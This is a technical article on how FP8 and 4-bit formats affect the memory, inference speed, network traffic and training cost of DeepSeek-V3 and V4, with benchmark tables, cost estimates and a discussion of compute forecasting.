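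The FP8 model leaves about 457 GB free on the H200 server. Much of this goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Zhao and colleagues put the cache for DeepSeek-V3 at about 70 KB per token in BF16, so the free memory could hold the cache for at most 6.5 million tokens, shared among all users of the server.

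Smaller weights also speed up generation. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must read every weight the model uses. It does only two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, but an H100 could do about 590 in the time it takes to fetch one weight, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so it takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of BF16 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. A single user can therefore get at most about 210 tokens per second. In FP8, reading the weights takes 2.4 milliseconds, and the limit doubles to about 420.

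Serving many users together uses the GPU more efficiently, because it can read the weights once to produce a token for each user. By the same calculation, reading from memory limits speed until the GPU handles about 300 tokens at once. A mixture-of-experts model needs more tokens to reach that point, since they are spread over many experts and each expert processes only a few. When processing a user's prompt, however, the model can work on thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic usually limits speed, and FP8 helps mainly by making the multiplications faster.

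### Network traffic between experts

When the experts sit on different GPUs, the network can become the bottleneck. Zhao and colleagues work out how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if nothing but the network held it back. They assume that each GPU holds one expert and handles about 32 tokens at a time, and that each token goes to nine experts, eight chosen for it and one that all tokens share. A token's activations are about 7,000 numbers wide, and the network carries 50 GB per second. Each number takes one byte on the way out, in FP8, and two on the way back, in BF16:

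(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s = 120.96 microseconds

If both directions used BF16, the sum in brackets would be 4 and the exchange would take 161.28 microseconds.

Each of the model's 61 layers needs two such exchanges, because the system splits its work into two batches and computes on one while the other is in transit. Using FP8 on the outward trip cuts the network time per token by a quarter, from 19.7 milliseconds with BF16 both ways to 14.76. This raises the theoretical maximum speed from about 51 tokens per second to 67. Using FP8 in both directions, which Zhao and colleagues were testing, would raise it to about 100.

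Real systems are slower. Zhao and colleagues elsewhere use 40 GB per second as a realistic network speed, which would lower the two ceilings to about 54 and 41. They also assume that all computation can be done during communication, but with long texts, attention often takes longer than communication. On NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs at 900 GB per second, the same exchange would take only 6.72 microseconds, so FP8 would save far less time.

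### DeepSeek-V4 and 4-bit weights

By 2026, DeepSeek was storing most of its weights in fewer than 8 bits. DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. DeepSeek labels the base models, which have only been pretrained, "FP8 Mixed". It labels the chat models "FP4 + FP8 Mixed", because they store the expert weights in 4 bits and most other parameters in FP8. Most of the attention cache is also in FP8, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

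The 4-bit format is MXFP4. Each number has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, which allows only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The shared scales work as in MXFP8 and bring the storage to 4.25 bits per number.

The routed experts hold about 97% of Pro's parameters, calculated from the dimensions listed in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, so storing them in 4 bits shrinks nearly all of the model. The whole model would take 1,600 GB in FP8 but takes roughly 875 GB with 4-bit experts. Eight B200s, from the Blackwell generation, have about 1,440 GB, so here too the model fits on one server with 4-bit experts but not in FP8. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes running Pro on eight B200s.

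DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes quantization-aware training, in which the model is trained with the same rounding that will be applied when it runs. During post-training, the phase that turns a base model into a chat model, the software rounds the FP32 master weights to FP4 and then converts them to FP8 for the multiplications. The second conversion loses nothing as long as the scales within a 128×128 block don't differ too much, and DeepSeek found that they didn't. For example, an FP4 value of 3 with a scale of 2^−5 is 0.09375, or 1.5 × 2^−4, which E4M3 can store exactly. Because the conversion is exact, DeepSeek could reuse its FP8 training software unchanged.

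The activations multiplied by the 4-bit weights are still in FP8. Current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 at the same peak speed as FP8 by FP8, so the gain from 4-bit weights comes from reading less data from memory. LMSYS notes that generating text for a few users at a time depends heavily on how fast the GPU can read the expert weights, and storing them in 4 bits nearly halves the amount of data to read.

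Other developers have made similar choices. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also stores its experts in MXFP4, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking uses 4-bit integers with one scale for every 32 weights. Some large language models therefore still use integers, though Kimi K2 Thinking uses them only for its experts' weights.

### NVIDIA's 4-bit version of V4-Pro

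NVIDIA (2026) has published a version of V4-Pro in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, with a table that compares it with an "FP8" baseline:

| Benchmark | "FP8" baseline | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 88.51 | 88.42 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 68.67 | 69.33 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | 96.49 | 98.25 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 53.45 | 53.75 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 76.53 | 75.68 |
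| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 51.39 | 50.69 |

The baseline is DeepSeek's official August release of V4-Pro, whose experts already had 4-bit weights, so this result doesn't show that a model loses nothing when its weights go from 8 bits to 4. SemiAnalysis reports that the model's configuration file sets the experts' data type to FP4, and DeepSeek's launch command, reproduced in Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, selects an MXFP4 routine for them. The label is probably NVIDIA's shorthand, since NVIDIA elsewhere gives V4-Pro's precision as "FP8 Mixed (MoE experts in FP4, other parameters in FP8)".

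For the smaller Flash model, NVIDIA (2026) labels the corresponding baseline "MXFP4 (source)" and explains the conversion to NVFP4. NVFP4 uses the same eight magnitudes as MXFP4 but has an E4M3 scale for every 16 numbers, so the conversion keeps the weight bits and rewrites only the scales. The converted model is slightly larger, but it can make computation faster because NVFP4 also puts the experts' activations into 4 bits. Blackwell's Tensor Cores reach their highest speed only when both inputs have 4 bits.

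NVIDIA gives this recipe only for Flash, but Pro's experts started out in the same format, so the table for Pro mainly tests 4-bit activations. The results are encouraging: NVFP4 scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on three, with no gap above two points. Four of the six comparisons use a single run of each model, so differences this small could easily be chance. The table doesn't measure how much accuracy, if any, DeepSeek lost by moving the expert weights from FP8 to FP4, because both columns are for models whose expert weights had already been moved to FP4.

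## What FP8 saved, and what it does to cost estimates and forecasts

### The cost of a run and the cost of a company

The best-known number about DeepSeek-V3 is its training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek-AI calculated it by multiplying the GPU hours of the official training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
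| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek-AI notes that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments, but many people read it as the cost of developing the model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares this to mistaking one item on a bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. It estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, have access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs of several kinds. It puts spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

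These figures don't contradict DeepSeek's, because they measure the cost of running a company, while DeepSeek's covers a single training run. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* guesses that the pretraining experiments used two to four times the compute of the reported run. At $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments would cost $11 million to $22 million, or $17 million to $28 million with the run included. The same article puts the cost of a year of DeepSeek's operations closer to $500 million. FP8 can shorten the run and some of the experiments, but it doesn't reduce salaries or the cost of collecting data.

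Patel and colleagues also play down the novelty of FP8, writing that leading US labs had used it in training "for some time". They say this in passing and don't name a lab or a model. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the claim some support by listing Inflection-2, a 2023 model from the US startup Inflection AI, among the early large-scale demonstrations of FP8. Patel and colleagues' claim is also compatible with DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek-AI first wrote that it had validated FP8 training on an extremely large model "for the first time", but Zhao and colleagues later claimed to be first only among open-source models.

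### How much compute the run used

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing this by 2.664 million GPU hours gives about 343 teraFLOPS per GPU. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) expresses such a speed as a share of the chip's peak, so it depends on which peak one chooses. It also depends on which operations one counts. Zhao and colleagues report 385 teraFLOPS because they include attention, which brings the count from 222 billion to 250 billion operations per token. They also give a figure of 432, which counts the whole attention matrix even though each token only attends to earlier ones. All three describe the same run at the same speed:

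| Operations counted | TeraFLOPS per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| With attention to earlier tokens | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| With the whole attention matrix | 432 | 44% | 22% |

Zhao and colleagues report their MFU relative to the BF16 peak, although most of the multiplications ran in FP8. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated an MFU of 23% in early 2025, counting only the active parameters and using the FP8 peak. But it assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, which peaks at about 1,500 teraFLOPS. Zhao and colleagues say they used the faster SXM version, so the figure should be 17%. The mistake doesn't affect Epoch AI's main conclusion that DeepSeek's reported GPU hours are plausible and there is no evidence of under-reporting.

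The choice of peak matters more when the size of the model or dataset is unknown. Epoch AI explains in *Estimation* how it fills in its database of models. It prefers to count operations directly. When it can't, it multiplies the chip hours by the peak speed and an assumed utilization, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. One early outside estimate for V3 used this method with 2.8 million hours, an FP8 peak of 1,400 teraFLOPS and a utilization of 40%, and got about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which was 1.7 times too high. With the correct peak of 1,979 teraFLOPS, the estimate would have been 2.4 times too high, because V3 ran far below 40% of the FP8 peak. With the BF16 peak, it would have been 4.0 × 10^24, which is fairly close.

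The BF16 peak is not always the right one to use. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a set of benchmark tables, lists 784 teraFLOPS per GPU for Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 on 1,024 H100s, which is 40% of the FP8 peak. Llama is a dense model, so every token uses all its parameters. For V3 on the same number of H100s, with DeepSeek's scaling groups, an earlier release of NVIDIA's software reached only 330 teraFLOPS, or 17%. The assumption of 40% was therefore reasonable for a dense model, but failed for V3 because V3 is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek's engineers achieved higher throughput per chip on V3 than NVIDIA's software did.

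Communication is a large part of the difficulty. Epoch AI calculates that sending each token's activations to eight experts in 16 bits over the network between servers would take more than 11 days for the forward pass alone. Returning the results and doing the same in the backward pass would bring the total to several times that, in a run that lasted about 55 days. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by computing during the transfers and limiting each token to experts on at most four servers.

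### Why twice the peak speed does not halve the cost

FP8 doubles the speed of some matrix multiplications and leaves much of the other work unchanged. If a fraction f of the training time runs twice as fast, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/2)

If f is 60%, the run takes 40% + 30% = 70% of its former time, so it is 1.43 times as fast and costs 30% less. To halve the cost, FP8 would have to speed up everything, including attention, communication and the optimizer.

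Converting numbers to FP8 also takes time. Conversion takes up a larger share of the time when multiplications are small, because the work of a multiplication grows with all three dimensions of the matrices, while the work of converting an input grows with only two. In V3, each of the 256 routed experts may receive only about 128 tokens at once, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's training software. Tensor Cores need thousands of tokens to reach their best speed. The CPU also has to launch each conversion as a separate task, and with hundreds of experts the GPU may have to wait for the CPU.

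Wang and colleagues measured how much time FP8 conversion adds to sending activations to the experts. With V3's dimensions and eight GPUs, the transfer took 1.276 milliseconds in BF16 and 0.905 in FP8, a speed-up of 1.41 times. Converting to FP8 and back took another 0.175 milliseconds, which reduced the speed-up to 1.18 times. They count up to twelve conversions in one forward and backward pass through a mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek's design. Their alternative keeps the data in FP8 for longer and needs two.

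Measured gains are accordingly well below a factor of two. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts them at roughly 10% to 25% for large mixture-of-experts models. There are also figures from *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-parameter Ling-1T from the Chinese company Ant Group, and from *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025), which tested small dense models:

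| Model and hardware | Speed compared with BF16 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| V3 on GB200 | +22% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| V3 on GB200 | +28% | NVIDIA |
| V3 on GB300 | +13% | NVIDIA |
| V3 on B200, FP8 only in the experts | +7% | PyTorch |
| V3 on Hopper, standard FP8 software | −4% to +3% | Wang and colleagues |
| V3 on Hopper, redesigned data flow | +1% to +16% | Wang and colleagues |
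| Ling-1T | +15% | *Every Activation Boosted* |
| Dense models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | +4% to +19% | *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* |

Most of PyTorch's headline 41% gain for V3 came from a change of communication library, not from MXFP8. The BF16 baseline processed 651 tokens per second. Switching to DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for communication between experts, raised this by 32% to 859, and adding MXFP8 raised it by about another 7% to 918. MXFP8's share might grow, since the software could not yet use it for the attention and shared-expert layers in this setup.

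In the introduction to *FP8-Flow-MoE*, Wang and colleagues write that their method is up to 21% faster than BF16, but in their table that is the gain over standard FP8 software, which was slower than BF16 in that test. The gain over BF16 is 16%. They also turned off the overlap of computation and communication, so the results may not carry over to a well-tuned production run.

NVIDIA's BF16 and MXFP8 runs divided the model among the GPUs in the same way on GB300 but not on GB200, so some of the 28% on GB200 may come from the different division. The comparison may still be fair, because FP8 activations take less memory and a developer can use the space to choose a faster arrangement. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts the saving at about 16 GB per GPU for V3. But FP8 doesn't always save memory. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, standard FP8 software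 needed 73 GB per GPU, compared with 64 GB for BF16.

### What FP8 saved DeepSeek

DeepSeek has not published a BF16 speed for the full model, so one can only estimate the saving. If FP8 made pretraining 10% to 25% faster, the same run in BF16 would have taken 2.9 million to 3.3 million GPU hours instead of 2.66 million. At $2 per hour, FP8 would have saved $0.5 million to $1.3 million. The true figure could be lower, given the results on Hopper, or higher, since DeepSeek wrote its own code and also used FP8 to reduce network traffic. The assumed rental price affects the cost estimate more than FP8 does. At $3 per hour, the reported total would have been $8.4 million.

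The mixture-of-experts design saved far more than FP8 did. Zhao and colleagues put training compute at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, almost 10 times as many. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. According to Interconnects, Llama took 30.8 million GPU hours, 11 times as many as V3, which would cost about $62 million at the same $2 per hour. Nearly all of the gap comes from V3 doing fewer operations per token rather than doing each one faster.

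That comparison covers only cost, but V3 also did better than Llama on most benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes V3's high performance relative to its compute to better algorithms, noting that even the much smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and scored considerably lower. FP8 can't explain this, since it makes operations faster but doesn't make a model learn more from each one.

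### How fast developers are adopting FP8

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 837 notable models released since 2008 and identifies the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it would become the standard by around 2028.

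The study's main weakness is that developers of many prominent recent models disclose little about how they trained them. Epoch AI also observes that models using a new format early tend to be among the largest of their year, and data is often missing for those models. The study could therefore date the shift too late, at least for the largest models. Misclassification is a smaller problem. Epoch AI used a language model to read papers and code, and found 8 errors when it checked 194 models by hand.

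Evidence from 2026 suggests that FP8 is becoming normal for large mixture-of-experts models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists MiniMax-M2, Ling-2.0 and V3 as large models trained with DeepSeek's style of scaling. The three models are all Chinese, so they are weak evidence about the leading US labs. In NVIDIA's benchmark tables from late 2025, gpt-oss-120b ran in BF16 on every system. In the tables for the 26.08 software release, every listed model has an MXFP8 configuration, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. These tables show what NVIDIA recommends, and NVIDIA wants to sell chips whose advantage lies partly in low precision.

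### Compute forecasts

A format change raises the speed of a given chip once, but a chart of peak speeds can make the increase look like part of a steady trend. The A100, the H100's predecessor, peaks at 312 teraFLOPS in BF16. The H100 peaks at 3.2 times that speed in BF16 and 6.3 times that speed in FP8. Anyone who extrapolates the 6.3-fold increase assumes that every future generation will also bring a new format with half as many bits.

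Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading models has grown by about 4.2 times a year, partly because hardware speed has grown by 1.41 times a year. The rest comes mostly from using more chips for longer. If FP8 doubled training speed, the gain would equal two years of hardware progress, but a measured gain of 22% equals only seven months of it, or about seven weeks of growth in total training compute.

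Forecasters can also count FP8 twice. They often multiply hardware progress by algorithmic progress to predict the cost of a capability. A hardware trend includes FP8's gain if it uses FP8 speeds. An algorithmic trend includes it too if it measures progress by the GPU hours or dollars needed to reach a capability, because FP8 reduces both. A real gain of 1.22 would then count as 1.22 × 1.22, or 1.49. Measuring algorithmic progress in operations avoids this, provided that an operation counts the same in any format, as it does in Epoch AI's database.

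The assumed precision can change a forecast by a factor of two. Consider how much compute 100,000 H100s could supply to a training run of 120 days:

| Assumed speed per GPU | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 40% of the BF16 peak | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| 40% of the FP8 peak | 8.2 × 10^26 |
| V3's speed in training (385 teraFLOPS) | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| NVIDIA's FP8 benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B (784 teraFLOPS) | 8.1 × 10^26 |

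A forecast based on BF16 would have been about right for a model like V3, even though V3 trained in FP8. One based on FP8 would have been right only for a dense model, and only if a real run could match NVIDIA's benchmark.

Newer systems can reach higher utilization. In 2026, NVIDIA announced a record of 1,648 teraFLOPS per GPU for pretraining V3 on 256 GB300s, "~3x" its earlier result of 606 on GB200s. NVIDIA didn't state the number format in the announcement, but its *Performance* lists the same workload at 1,640 teraFLOPS in MXFP8. The GB300's dense FP8 peak is about 5,000 teraFLOPS, so utilization was roughly 33%, compared with DeepSeek's 19% on H800s. Applying V3's original utilization to a new run could therefore greatly underestimate its throughput. However, NVIDIA's benchmarks force tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which isn't guaranteed in a real run.

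The "~3x" speedup is actually 2.7x, and most of it comes from software. In the same table, GB200s reach 1,280 teraFLOPS with current software, so the newer chip is only 1.28 times as fast as the GB200. The remaining factor of 2.1 is the improvement on the GB200 since the earlier result.

At the listed speed of 6,304 tokens per second per GPU, processing V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 650,000 GB300 hours, a quarter of the GPU hours DeepSeek needed. Pretraining would be cheaper than DeepSeek's if a GB300 cost less than about $8 per hour. None of this improvement comes from switching to 8 bits, since DeepSeek had already done so.

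The next format change would be from FP8 to FP4, and NVIDIA's tables suggest the gain will again depend on the model. On GB300s, the dense Llama 3.1 405B trains 43% faster in NVFP4 than in MXFP8, while Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model from NVIDIA, trains only 4% faster.
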